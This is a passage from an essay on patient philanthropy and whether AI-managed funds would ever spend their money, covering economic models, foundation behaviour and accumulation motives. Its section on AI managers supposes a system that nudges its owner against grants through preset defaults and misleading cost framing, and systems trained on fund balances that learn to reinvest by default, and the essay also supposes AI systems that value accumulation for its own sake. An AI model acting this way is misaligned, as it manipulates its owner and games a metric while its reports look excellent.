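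Two other arguments do not depend on interest rates. Donors learn over time, and someone giving money away two hundred years ago could not have known to buy bed nets against malaria. It would also be a coincidence if now were the best moment in history to spend money.

If η = 1 and the present is an ordinary time, then under both Trammell's rule of thumb and the consumption formula, a patient donor should still spend some of the fund each year. The share should equal the yearly risk that extinction, seizure or changing values make the money useless. Trammell estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, were spending about 5 percent a year, and thought this was a little high.

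The long waits come from sharing a cause with less patient donors. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that in the simplest settings the patient donor spends nothing early on and the impatient donors spend nothing later. The impatient donors are already funding the cause now, so the patient donor can do more by funding it later. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concludes that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

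Trammell has guessed that a patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one ordinary donor of equal wealth should wait about fifty years. A fund that aims to raise human consumption in general would have to wait until it held a large share of the world's wealth, perhaps a thousand years. At that size, its own spending would make further spending much less useful, and the gain from growing would no longer outweigh the risk of loss. The waiting would then end, but Trammell accepts that a fund would probably never reach that point. In the interview, Trammell very tentatively put the yearly risk of losing a long-lived institution to seizure or changed values at half a percent. At that rate, a fund has about a 78 percent chance of lasting fifty years and a 0.7 percent chance of lasting a thousand.

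### What the critics say

The advantage of waiting may be smaller than it looks. The forum post *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares a 5.2 percent real return on shares over 125 years with 2.62 percent annual growth in the incomes of the world's poorest tenth. If η = 1, a gift to them gains about 2.6 percent in value every year it waits, forever. A reader doubted that money loses its value to people so slowly as they get richer. The author redid the calculation with η = 1.59, a figure the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses, and found a best date. As poor people grow richer on their own, a gift of any size can do less good.

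The higher η also makes waiting much less profitable from the start. For a small gift, the yearly gain from waiting is the return minus η times the growth in incomes, or about 1 percent. A commenter suggested treating a 1 percent yearly risk of losing the money as a cut in the return, from 5.2 to 4.2 percent, which leaves a gain of about 0.03 percent a year. For this cause at least, a donor would need to know η and the risk of loss far more accurately than anyone does before choosing to wait a century rather than give today.

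Critics also ask why the donor should do the investing. If poor people received the money now, they could buy the same shares and leave their descendants the same fortune in a hundred years, or spend some of it on things they need more. Trammell answers that they would save too little, because people discount their own futures and care less about their descendants than about themselves. The disagreement is over whether a donor may overrule the recipients' own choices for the sake of people not yet born, which no estimate of investment returns can resolve.

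A donor trying to prevent a catastrophe cannot assume that the same opportunity will exist later. The forum post *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* argues that the case for patience does not carry over straightforwardly to causes that concern the far future. It tentatively favours spending over saving at current levels, even for people who think the decisive moments lie far ahead.

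There is also some evidence about how managers behave while money waits to be spent. *The Quick Spending and the Dead* (2021) compares charitable foundations before and after the donor's death, because the timing of the death is close to random. Overheads and payouts change in ways that suggest managers start to run the foundation for their own comfort and security once the donor is no longer watching. When Robert Wiblin and colleagues interviewed Trammell, Wiblin also worried about appearances, since groups that devote nearly everything to their own growth have almost always turned out to be scams. Trammell replied that the reasoning would be public and that spending would start once the fund was large enough.

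A newer version of the argument shortens the wait. In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that donors could earn 10 to 100 times their money from advanced AI. They discuss the case for spending most of it during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, when money could hire AI workers to improve biological defences or computer security. They consider the argument much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that giving money away well may depend on slow practical experience, which adding AI workers can't speed up. In this version, the waiting would at least end with a specific event, though donors would have to agree on when it had begun.

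### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, has put the idea into practice. It started the Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million from its first supporters, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Trammell sits on the committee that manages the fund. The money is meant to grow until an exceptional opportunity to protect humanity's future appears, which could take years or centuries.

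Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* gives the fund's balance as $3,249,320. The fund makes one small grant a year, worth less than 1 percent of its assets, to keep the committee in practice. It gave $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in September 2025. The 2025 grant went to METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Together, the three grants equal about 0.3 percent of the current balance. Founders Pledge intends to make the fund independent after ten years, or once it holds $100 million.

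A few years with little spending cannot count against a fund that said it would wait. The weak point is the condition for spending, because the committee has to recognise an extraordinary moment when it comes. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, before the fund existed, Trammell advised patient donors to hold on to their money, since most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were willing to pay for the response. That advice may have been correct, but if a pandemic that shuts down much of the world does not qualify, donors can fairly ask for examples of what would.

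### A fund that may not survive

Suppose the woman's $1 million grows by 5 percent a year, but each year there is a 2 percent chance that she loses all of it through theft, war or a change in the law. Its expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability, grows by 2.9 percent a year (1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029), so waiting another year always raises it.

| Years of waiting | Chance that the fund survives | Value if it survives | Expected value |
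|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | $3.4 million | $2.0 million |
| 50 | 36% | $11.5 million | $4.2 million |
| 100 | 13% | $131.5 million | $17.4 million |
| 200 | 1.8% | $17.3 billion | $304 million |

After 35 years she has more likely than not lost everything. After 200 years the expected value is 304 times what she started with, but almost all of that comes from a less than 2 percent chance that she is a billionaire. If she waits forever, she is certain to lose the money eventually, yet a system that maximises the expected size of the fund would never recommend spending it.

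Expected value is a better guide when many people run separate risks. Among a thousand owners with funds like hers, about eighteen would still have their money after 200 years, and together they would hold around $300 billion. Someone who cares only about the total might accept that. Wiblin suggested in the interview that splitting up a large fund could reduce the danger of seizure. This helps against a thief or a bad manager, but much less against a war or revolution that wipes out every fund at once.

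The answer changes if each extra dollar she spends does less good than the one before. Let the good she does be ln(1 + W), where W is the amount spent in millions of dollars. Spending $1 million today is then worth 0.69. The best single date to spend everything is year 41, when the fund would hold $7.4 million. That plan has an expected worth of 0.93, but it also has a 56 percent chance of ending with nothing to spend.

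### Ways to make sure that a date arrives

In all of these examples, a final date guarantees that a best plan exists, though the plan may put off nearly everything until the end. If the drinker knows she will die at eighty, she drinks the wine at the last moment. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* points out that the stars will eventually burn out, but that deadline is of no practical use to a donor. People usually plan around their own deaths, but a fund run by an AI system has no natural lifespan, so the owner has to put a final date in the instruction.

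The instructions don't need to mention physical limits, because a competent system can find out for itself that growth is slowing. But those limits may not be enough to make it start spending. Koopmans's economy has falling returns and a ceiling on capital per person, and the splurge still never comes, because the population keeps growing. Limits help only if they also apply to the population, or if returns fall too low to make up for the risk of loss.

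Satiation has a similar weakness. A donor could stop saving once the fund can solve all the world's problems, but the cost of solving them might grow faster than the fund. A limit on what each person can enjoy does not help when there are always more people. The limit has to apply to the whole purpose, as it would if the woman asked for a nature reserve of 10,000 hectares and nothing more. The system cannot work out from market data how much is enough for her, so she has to tell it.

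Another remedy, from Shiell, is to rule out any plan under which consumption per person ever falls. A splurge uses up capital and leaves people with less to live on afterwards, so this rule prevents splurges and removes the reason to save for one. Under the best remaining plan, consumption rises steadily to the golden rule level and stays there. Later generations must agree not to take more than that, even when they could. An owner could adapt this by ordering yearly spending that never has to fall. She would have to order it explicitly, since a system trying to maximise the total would not adopt a restriction that only lowers it.

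Treating risk as a discount rate works for an owner who gets less out of each extra dollar, as the date in year 41 shows. The post *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* includes catastrophe, seizure and value drift among these risks. But an owner who cares only about expected dollars and earns a 5 percent return should wait forever if the yearly risk is below about 4.8 percent and spend at once if it is above. The system can estimate the risk, but the owner has to tell it what to do about it. If she asks for the best chance that at least $5 million reaches medical research, the system should spend in year 33, with a 51 percent chance of success, but if she asks for the highest expected amount, it should never spend.

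She could also settle for a date that is good enough. Any such date is arbitrary, because one more year would have been better. But in the example with risk, she loses 2.9 percent of the expected value by stopping a year early and all of it by never stopping, so an arbitrary date seems worth accepting. The AI can't calculate that date from an order to get the best result, so again it must be in the instruction.

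None of these dates is much use if she can postpone it when it arrives. If she asks an intent-aligned system for one more year, it will probably agree. The presentist donor could sign a contract in 2017 to spend the money in 2067, and would resent it when 2067 came. MacAskill and Davidson discuss handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. Binding herself this way has a real drawback, because she was waiting partly to learn what to do with the money. She can reduce that drawback by fixing the date by which the system must spend the money while staying free to change what it buys.

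## Why the pressure to reinvest may never ease

An owner who does not want to fix a date can instead name a condition, such as a size the fund must reach before spending starts. This works only if growth brings the fund closer to meeting the condition. Some conditions become harder to meet as fast as the fund grows, so an AI system that followed one perfectly would never spend anything.

### Enough for her, or more than the others

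Suppose the woman with $1 million tells her system to start spending when the fund is a thousand times its starting size. This is an absolute condition, because it depends only on her own fund. At a continuous return of 30 percent, the fund reaches that size in about 23 years, and at 5 percent it still gets there, but in 138 years.

Now suppose she tells the system to start spending when she owns a tenth of the world's wealth. This condition is relative, since it also depends on what everyone else does. If the world's wealth is $500 trillion, she begins with one part in 500 million. If everyone else also earns 30 percent and reinvests all of it, then after 23 years she has $1 billion and still owns one part in 500 million. Her share grows only if other people spend more than she does or earn a lower return. However fast the world's wealth grows, at most ten owners can each hold a tenth of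 it at once.

Some conditions for spending that look absolute are partly relative to other people's wealth. Trammell and Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of the median American house can buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If the house costs $400,000, a 10,000-hectare nature reserve would cost about $25 million today at that rate. With a 30 percent annual return, she could afford it in eleven years if land prices didn't change. But the supply of land is fixed, and people whose fortunes are growing at 30 percent a year may bid up its price.

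The table assumes that she earns 30 percent and spends nothing, and that the price of land rises as fast as other people's wealth.

| Her condition | Others spend nothing | Others spend 2.5% of their wealth a year | Others spend 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand times the starting sum | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years |
| The price of 10,000 hectares | never | about 130 years | 21 years |
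| A tenth of the world's wealth | never | about 710 years | about 120 years |

The last column shows what other owners would spend if they followed the consumption formula with δ = 0 and η = 2. So a relative condition may still be met within a few lifetimes if other people are soon satisfied, but she can't control whether they are.

Few owners would ask for a tenth of the world, but the conditions they are more likely to set, such as "once our position is secure" or "once we can hold our own against the big foundations", are also relative. The plan encourages this wording because Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is about humans capturing as much flexible influence as their competitors. A relative condition isn't always a mistake. If an owner wants to win an auction for land or influence an election, her share of the money matters more than the amount. An intent-aligned system would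 probably ask which kind of condition she meant, but it would have no reason to overrule her if she chose the relative one.

### What it costs to spend early

At a 5 percent return, a dollar spent today leaves the fund about $4.50 smaller in thirty years. At 30 percent, it leaves the fund about $8,100 smaller. If she asks her system what a $100,000 grant for medical research would cost her, it can truthfully answer that the fund would be $810 million smaller in thirty years, and with answers like that she may never make a grant.

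The figure is correct but misleading, because she will also be much richer in thirty years. With δ = 0 and η = 2, her consumption under the best plan grows by 15 percent a year and is 90 times as high after thirty years. An extra dollar is then worth 1/8,100 as much to her as at the start, so spending the $8,100 would add as much to her wellbeing as spending $1 at the start.

For an owner with an absolute condition, it makes more sense to measure early spending by how long it delays reaching the target. If she spends a tenth of the fund today, she reaches the target 0.105/r years later, where r is the annual return. That is about two years at a 5 percent return, but only four months at 30 percent. A higher return therefore shortens the delay, even though it increases the future dollars she gives up by spending early.

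With a relative condition, however, no rate of return makes up for the spending. If she spends a tenth of her fund while everyone else reinvests, her share of the world's wealth falls by a tenth and stays there. She can regain the lost share only when the others spend too.

### Saving for a larger share

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models what happens when many households reason this way at once. They expect AI to take over all human work at some unknown date. Wages will then go to whoever controls the AI systems, and richer households will control more of them. The total amount of labour stays fixed, so one household can get more of it only if another gets less.

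A parameter, λ, sets how much wealth matters. When λ = 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. When λ = 1, a household that is 10 percent richer than another on the day AI arrives gets 10 percent more. Capital therefore has a value beyond the income it earns. For each extra unit, this additional value is

p × (λ/k) × V,

where p is the chance that AI arrives next year, k is the household's capital, and V is the present value to the household of all the wages that its AI labour would later earn. The closer AI seems, the more each household wants to save.

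Maresca ran the model with two sets of forecasts for the arrival date, one based on the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates and the other from the forecasting site Metaculus. Without competition for shares, the one-year interest rate starts at about 3 percent under both. With λ = 1, it starts at 9.85 percent on Cotra's forecasts and 16.34 percent on Metaculus's, which give more weight to the next few years. Raising λ to 4 adds only another one or two percentage points. Thirty-year rates also rise, from 7.21 to 12.22 percent on Cotra's forecasts and from 5.66 to 12.47 percent on Metaculus's.

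Households in the model begin by saving about 80 percent of the economy's output. Without the competition for shares, they would save less than usual and run down their capital for the first five to twelve years, because they expect to be much richer later. The competition therefore reverses the effect of expecting a boom. But all the households start out equal and save equally, so their shares never change and the extra saving gains them nothing. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

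Maresca calls the saving figures extreme, and so far the race to save has not shown up among American households. They saved 3.8 percent of their income in September 2026, down from 5.1 percent a year earlier (Mark, 2026, *Americans are saving just 3.8% of their income*). Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *The economy grew 3.4% this summer* (2026) think gains in AI-related shares are helping richer households keep spending. The comparison with the model is loose because the official saving rate covers only households and excludes gains from rising share prices. Most people also probably don't hold the beliefs about AI assumed in the model.

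A commenter on the forum post *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, which summarises the model, objected that the saving isn't wasted because it pays for data centres, which bring AI and its benefits sooner. The reply called this a reasonable criticism and suggested that both mechanisms probably operate. The objection weakens the claim that everyone loses by saving, but a household that saves to speed up AI is still postponing its spending.

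In the model, the extra reason to save disappears on the day AI arrives, because that day settles every household's share for good. An owner who had promised to spend "once the shares are settled" could then begin. But if richer owners could keep winning larger shares, through new technology or changes in the law, they would have the same reason every year to save more and put off spending.

### Managers who prefer a large fund

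Managers may add to the pressure from outside competition by holding on to money for their own comfort and security, as law professor Brian Galle's comparison of foundations in *The Quick Spending and the Dead* suggested. Galle adds that a manager's reputation may depend on the size of the fund, and cites a survey in which managers favoured accumulation because they could see it.

Galle used records of about 6,000 American foundations, mostly from 1960 to 1992, that listed which donors were still alive. When the last donor died, the share of spending that went on administration rose by about 12 percent, or 2 percentage points. The share of assets paid out each year fell by about 7 percent, or 0.6 percentage points from an average of 9.1 percent. The death of one of two donors had no measurable effect, which suggests that having at least one donor alive to watch the foundation made the difference.

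The evidence that administrative costs rose is stronger than the evidence that payouts fell. When Galle accounted for investment returns, using a smaller set of records, the rise in costs was larger but the fall in payouts was no longer statistically significant. Living donors might also pay out more because they can add money to the fund. Galle responds that payouts peaked shortly before donors died, when they had little left to add. Even if the effect is real, a fall of 0.6 points is far from permanent deferral. The slower decline towards the legal minimum that followed may matter more, though Galle could not show that managers' motives caused it.

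Brody's *Charitable Endowments and the Democratization of Dynasty* suggests that managers may influence how much charities save more than donors do. The philanthropist Julius Rosenwald, a trustee of the University of Chicago, complained that trustees routinely added unrestricted gifts to the permanent endowment. The university had $43 million in endowments, yet often could not find a few thousand dollars for something useful. In the year to June 1996, Harvard earned $1.8 billion on its endowment and spent $322 million of it. The rest would have roughly covered Harvard's entire annual budget.

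Brody also reports an explanation from the economist and law professor Henry Hansmann. Many trustees come from business and are comfortable with investment results, which are much easier to measure than the quality of teaching. Universities also seem to compete to have the largest endowment, an unwritten goal that depends on what the others have, so all but one must fail to meet it.

Defenders of large endowments have several answers. The economist James Tobin described trustees as "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present", whose duty is to treat each generation equally. Other scholars argue that people who choose to work for a charity usually share its aims. Brody agrees with Hansmann's criticisms but points out that most of them apply equally to families who save, and that endowments provide capital for the rest of the economy. Inside Philanthropy's *In Defense of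 Perpetuity, Part Two* argues that a lasting foundation can also support causes that its founder's generation ignored or opposed, such as climate and transgender rights. Galle accepts in *Pay it forward?* that accumulated money could be valuable in times of acute need.

These are good reasons to have money available later, but an endowment gains little from having it if it never draws on its capital, even in an emergency. Rosenwald thought hard times were when institutions most needed money they were free to spend. Economic theory may not settle how fast a foundation should spend. *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (Dorf on Law, 2016) describes a panel, including Galle, that reached this conclusion quite readily.

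### Would an AI manager be different?

An obedient AI manager would lack most of the motives that Galle describes. It would have no salary to protect or career to advance, and it would not need a comfortable office or enjoy running the largest fund in the city. If it is intent-aligned in Christiano's sense, it would not put its own survival ahead of the owner's purpose either. But it would also lack some of the motives that lead human trustees to spend, such as the wish to see a new hospital open while they are still on the board.

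The company that supplies the system could bring the old motives back. If it charges 1 percent of the fund each year, it earns $10,000 a year from the woman's $1 million at the start and $10 million a year once she has $1 billion. If she then gives away half the fund, the company loses $5 million a year. It could discourage her from giving without making the system disobey her. The system could ask each January whether she wants to "continue growing" the fund, with "yes" already selected, and state the cost of any grant as what the money would be worth in thirty years if it stayed invested.

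Donor-advised funds in the United States are a partial parallel. A donor puts money into an account, and the account's sponsor invests it until the donor recommends a grant. Some sponsors have close ties to investment firms that profit from holding the assets. Galle's *The Quick Spending and the Dead* cites tax data suggesting that about a fifth of sponsors paid out nothing over the period studied, though the data do not show that fees were the reason.

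A flat fee would remove the company's financial interest in the size of the fund. A fee on grants would not be an obvious improvement, since the company would then profit from hasty grants.

Performance measures are a subtler danger, because they can affect the system itself. A balance is easy to check every day, while the value of medical research may be unclear for decades. If the supplier trains or selects its systems by the balances they reach, it could end up with systems that tend to reinvest whenever an instruction is vague, much as Rosenwald's trustees did with gifts that had no conditions. This would be a failure of alignment by Christiano's definition, but the owner might never notice it, because the accounts would look excellent. She could ask for a yearly report that lists hectares bought or trials funded before the balance.

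### What could ease the pressure

Other owners may decide they have enough and start to spend. Each one who does makes relative conditions easier for the rest to meet, as the table shows. But the owners who drop out are the easily satisfied ones, and as wealth moves to the keen savers who remain, her progress towards a tenth of the world's wealth could slow. Alex Imas doubts that people will tire of new kinds of goods, which is a reason to expect fewer owners to drop out.

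Returns may fall, which would ease the pressure to reinvest. Until now, accumulating capital has tended to lower its returns, because a third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands. Trammell and Patel expect this limit to disappear once robots can do all the work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise predicts that AI's need for capital will lead households to save enough to keep output growing.

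Even without full automation, returns may not fall far enough to remove the reason to wait. In the model of *Uneven Growth* (2022), the long-run return stays above people's time preference by

r − δ = p × η × α,

where p is the yearly rate at which fortunes dissipate and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. If p is 2 percent, η is 2 and capital receives 40 percent of income, the gap is 1.6 percentage points. If automation raises capital's share to 80 percent, the gap doubles. The return stays high partly because other people's fortunes keep breaking up. An AI-managed fund that never broke up would benefit from this every year, and its owner would always have some reason to let it grow.

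Falling returns make waiting less tempting, but they also make an absolute target take longer to reach. If the return drops from 30 percent to 5, the wait grows from 23 years to 138. A relative target gets no closer if everyone's return falls together.

Secure property would help more, because some owners accumulate in self-defence. An owner who was certain that nobody would take her fund or shut her out of the AI economy would need no reserve against either. Insurance might also remove some of that need. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) treats AI stocks as a hedge for households that fear losing their share of the economy, since these stocks would pay more if that happened. The hedge is only partial, because a household cannot trade away the risk to its future wages.

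Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doubts that anyone will respect property rights indefinitely, however large the fortune, and expects a working democracy to tax or confiscate the most extreme fortunes. An owner whose fund would attract confiscation if it grew too large should spend before it gets that big, but if a larger fund would protect her, as it might against a hostile bidder, she has a reason to keep accumulating. An AI system told only to "stay safe" could reasonably spend or accumulate.

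Owners could also agree to spend. If they all spent the same fraction of their wealth each year, nobody's share would change, and the households in Maresca's model would escape their trap. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines whether saving out of income from capital and AI labour can pay for the growth that is meant to follow. Heavy spending would reduce that saving, so growth might slow. But if it slowed for everyone, no owner would fall behind the others.

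But each owner would do better still by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. The owners would therefore have to check one another's accounts, which honest AI auditors might make fairly easy, and agree on what counts as spending, which could be harder. For example, an owner could build a private city and call it spending while still owning the city. Zvi raises this problem of definition against a proposed legal minimum for spending, because some investments are really a form of consumption, and expects such a rule to cause enormous waste.

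Goodwill may not be enough either. Bridgespan says in *Slow Philanthropy* that it knows little about what would increase giving, even among people committed to giving away much of their wealth. But if $1 billion is enough for the research she has in mind, the woman with an absolute condition can start in year 23 whether or not anyone else has spent anything.

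## Owners who want growth for its own sake

The woman who reaches her $1 billion target in year 23 may no longer want to spend the money because she has come to like watching it grow. If her AI system detects this and keeps reinvesting, it is still intent-aligned, but the medical research gets nothing. This can happen without a rival forcing her to wait or anyone making a mistake. Her instruction to spend later has become an instruction to keep growing the money, and a more obedient system would just keep reinvesting more reliably.

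### Money-making as an end

Karl Marx described accumulation for its own sake in *Capital* (1867). A weaver who sells cloth to buy food is finished once he has the food. A capitalist who buys goods to resell at a profit starts and ends with money, so no particular sum gives him a reason to stop. Marx called the capitalist a rational miser, who gets richer by reinvesting his money instead of hoarding it. But he thought competition forced capitalists to reinvest regardless of their personal tastes, so his account is mostly about that pressure.

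Max Weber argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905) that some Protestants came to treat steady profit as a duty and spending on pleasure as a temptation, and that the habit continued after the religious belief faded. Making money then became the purpose of life, which Weber thought made little sense if judged by a person's own happiness.

In the 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", Keynes distinguished the love of money as a means to enjoy life from the love of it as a possession. He hoped that within a century people would be rich enough to see the love of possession as a kind of illness. He also described a man who puts off every enjoyment, for whom it is always "jam to-morrow and never jam to-day". This man does not love his cat, only the cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. Unlike Weber's businessman, he believes he is saving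 for something. He would sincerely tell an AI system to save now and spend at a later date, but each time the date came he would find that the purpose lay further in the future.

### Adding wealth to the saving model

In Ramsey's model, people value wealth only for what it will buy. Economists can drop that assumption by letting wealth itself add to a person's satisfaction, which Luo, Nie and Zou (2021), in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality*, describe as increasingly common in models of whole economies. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, gives a simple version and calls it the "Capitalist Spirit" model, after Weber. A person with a given lifetime wealth spends c and keeps k. Total satisfaction is

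c^(1 − η)/(1 − η) + (k + γ)^(1 − α)/(1 − α).

The first part is the pleasure of spending, and η is the curvature of utility, as before. The second part is the pleasure of having wealth left over, and α is how fast the pleasure from each extra dollar fades as that wealth grows. When α = 1, the second part becomes the logarithm of k + γ. The constant γ limits the pleasure that the first dollars of spare wealth add, so people with little money spend all of it.

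Carroll sets η = 2, α = 1 and γ = 1. If c is the amount spent and k is the amount kept, both in millions of dollars, an extra dollar spent is worth 1/c² and an extra dollar kept is worth 1/(k + 1). The best plan makes the two equal. Someone with $5 million should therefore spend $2 million and keep $3 million, because 1/2² and 1/(3 + 1) both equal 1/4.

| Lifetime wealth | Spent | Kept | Share kept |
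|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | nothing | 0% |
| $5 million | $2 million | $3 million | 60% |
| $109 million | $10 million | $99 million | 91% |
| $10.1 billion | $100 million | $10 billion | 99% |

With $498 billion, the woman would spend about $705 million over her lifetime and keep 99.9 percent. Unlike in the ordinary saving formula, the share she keeps rises towards 100 percent as she gets richer, because her taste for more wealth declines more slowly than her taste for more consumption (α is smaller than η). If both declined equally fast, she would keep about half of any large fortune, and if her taste for wealth declined faster, the share she kept would shrink towards zero as she got richer.

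She doesn't have to be very greedy for this to happen. If she cared only a hundredth as much about keeping wealth as the person in the table, she would still keep a little over 90 percent of $10.1 billion. Carroll makes the same point: even a modest liking for wealth eventually outweighs the shrinking pleasure of one more dollar of consumption. Bill Gates, with an estimated $40 billion at the time and a 10 percent return, would have had to spend more than $10 million a day on things that do not last just to stop getting richer. At a 30 percent return, the owner of $498 billion would have to spend about $409 million a day. Buying art, estates or sports teams would not count, since these are mostly ways of holding wealth.

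### Why the rich save

The economist Joan Robinson complained that utility theory is circular, because it can explain any behaviour by assuming that people enjoy it. Carroll takes the complaint seriously and looks at the more ordinary explanations for why the rich save.

Saving for old age or emergencies doesn't seem to fully explain why the richest owners accumulate so much. Carroll simulated households that save for retirement and to protect themselves against uncertain income, then compared them with American survey data from the 1990s. Even when the simulated households valued future spending as much as present spending, the richest of them built up far less than the richest 1 percent of real ones. Someone who wanted to use up a fortune could buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. Households over 65 held about 55 percent of their wealth in this form on average, counting their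 homes and public pensions, but the richest 1 percent held only 10 percent. The wealth of the top 1 percent also did not noticeably fall after age 65. Fear of a very expensive illness could explain some of this saving, but is unlikely to explain a fortune of a billion dollars.

Rich people rarely say they save for their heirs, the other obvious reason to accumulate wealth. In a 1992 survey, only 2 percent of the richest households named an inheritance as their main reason to save, and only 4 percent put it among their top five. Eight wealthy people who discussed saving for three hours never mentioned bequests. Among rich elderly people without children, essentially nobody reported spending more than their income. The surveys included few such people, and what people say about their motives may not be true, but tax records support the surveys. Among Americans who died in 1982, those without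 children left almost exactly as much on average as those with children. *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* also uses a taste for wealth to explain why the two groups save alike.

People care where their money goes, but many put off deciding. *Bequest and Tax Planning*, a study of American estate tax returns, finds that a terminal illness lasting months or years reduces the reported estate by 15 to 20 percent. Medical bills and lost income do not explain the fall, which seems to come from tax planning near death. The study concludes that the wish to keep wealth while alive is stronger than the wish to plan who gets it. People also delay giving to charity. The law professor Louis Kaplow, in an article reviewed on the legal website Jotwell, points out that many people leave money to charity when they die, although giving it earlier would earn an income tax deduction and let them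 enjoy the result. Either a liking for wealth or procrastination would explain this. Kopczuk (2012), in *Taxation of Intergenerational Transfers and Wealth*, calls the evidence on bequest motives spotty and thinks it points to mixed motives, differences between people and a strong wish to keep control.

Economists do not fully agree that the rich save a larger share of their income. *Do the Rich Save More?* cites several studies from the 1990s in which the ratio of wealth to income was roughly the same across lifetime income groups. *Do the Rich Really Save More?* uses 2022 survey data and finds that only the top tenth or fifth of earners have unusually high wealth relative to their lifetime earnings. Excluding gains in the value of their assets narrows the gap but does not close it.

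Van Langenhove (2026), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, follows households as they move up and down the wealth ranking. Capital gains make up more than 80 percent of all saving by the richest tenth. As a share of labour income, saving rises strongly with wealth, but as a share of everything a household has available, it is stable or rises only moderately. This is some evidence against the steep climb in Carroll's model. The comparison is loose, though, because the model covers a whole lifetime and Van Langenhove's survey is not designed to capture billionaires. Because capital gains count as saving, a person who leaves shares alone while they rise saves a great deal without deciding anything, and an AI system that reinvests by default would make this even easier.

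An owner's promise to give money away is weak evidence of whether they want growth for its own sake. Signers of the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The promise is not legally binding. Because it allows giving by will, a signer can get richer every year until death without breaking it, so a growing fortune does not show whether the signer means to keep it.

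Carroll quotes the historian Frederic Cople Jaher, who found that Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson each promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth, then kept going after they reached it. But Carnegie gave away more than 90 percent of his fortune before he died, so an owner who ignores one stopping point may still spend the money eventually.

### What the records cannot separate

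The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score". Other rich people want rank among their peers, power, or the largest possible foundation. More wealth helps with each of these different aims, so Carroll argues that they all lead to nearly the same saving as a simple love of money.

An owner who wants her fortune to keep growing is also hard to tell from one who means to spend it later, because both reinvest every year. Even an owner's death may not show which she was, because someone who meant to spend at ninety can die at eighty. A large bequest to a hospital might be what she had always planned, or just the best remaining use for money she could no longer keep. We therefore cannot infer from historical saving rates how many owners would order the spending if they lived long enough.

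Handing the work to AI might affect owners differently depending on their motives. A person who loves running a business could lose interest once an AI system runs it for her, and might then be glad to spend the money. Someone who wants rank or power would not have that reason to stop accumulating.

Her system could also test whether she wants what she says she is saving for by offering her an early chance to buy it. Suppose she is saving for a nature reserve and 10,000 hectares come up for sale. Buying now would cost her half as much as waiting, even counting the growth she would give up. If she wants the reserve, she should accept. If she turns down several offers like this and has no better use for the money, she probably wants the growth itself. An intent-aligned system has reason to run this test, but if growth is what she wants, it will keep reinvesting.

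### Whether a few accumulators could own most of the economy

In the June 2026 interview with Trammell and Imas, Patel asked what happens if some people or AI systems value accumulation for its own sake. Patel argued that the richest people already behave this way. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but prefers to have the company build data centres. Firms and agents that grow also become more common over time, whether or not people approve of their aims, so those that value growth may eventually outnumber the rest.

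Trammell agreed that such people exist today and existed in the past, but said that "dissipation shocks" have kept them from taking over the economy. They left their fortunes to children who squandered them or to foundations that spent them. Patel suggested that longer lives, or trusts that keep accumulating, could end these shocks. A handful of such owners would then be enough to take over the economy, since their part of it would grow faster than the rest.

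As a rough calculation, suppose people who spend nothing own a thousandth of the world's wealth, and everyone earns the same return. If everyone else spends 2.5 percent of their wealth a year, as the saving formula recommends at a 5 percent return with δ = 0 and η = 2, the accumulators own half of all wealth after about 276 years. At a 30 percent return, the formula recommends that everyone else spend 15 percent a year, and the accumulators own half after about 46 years.

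When returns are high, accumulators' fortunes also have to dissipate far more severely to stop them from taking over. If a generation lasts thirty years, an accumulator's fortune must lose about half its value to ordinary spenders each generation to cancel the advantage at the 5 percent return. At 30 percent it must lose about 99 percent. Heirs and taxes that were enough to prevent a takeover in the past might therefore not be enough in a very fast-growing economy, even if people kept dying at the usual age.

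Imas replied that industrial tycoons accumulated capital and then bought things with it, including libraries, because once people have enough comforts they want others to admire them. Imas also argued that if owners tire of what capital can provide, returns will fall and the rich will have less reason to invest. Patel answered that a greedy industrialist who always wants more robots would keep robots valuable, and Trammell agreed. Patel also thought tycoons gave their money away largely because they were about to die. Imas accepted that death matters a great deal and that living forever would change the argument.

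Imas granted that Patel's story is right for anyone who wants accumulation for its own sake, but said that people's preferences do not usually work that way. Wealth might become so concentrated that a couple of exceptions would be enough for Patel's story to hold. Asked about that possibility, Imas said, "I have nothing to say about that."

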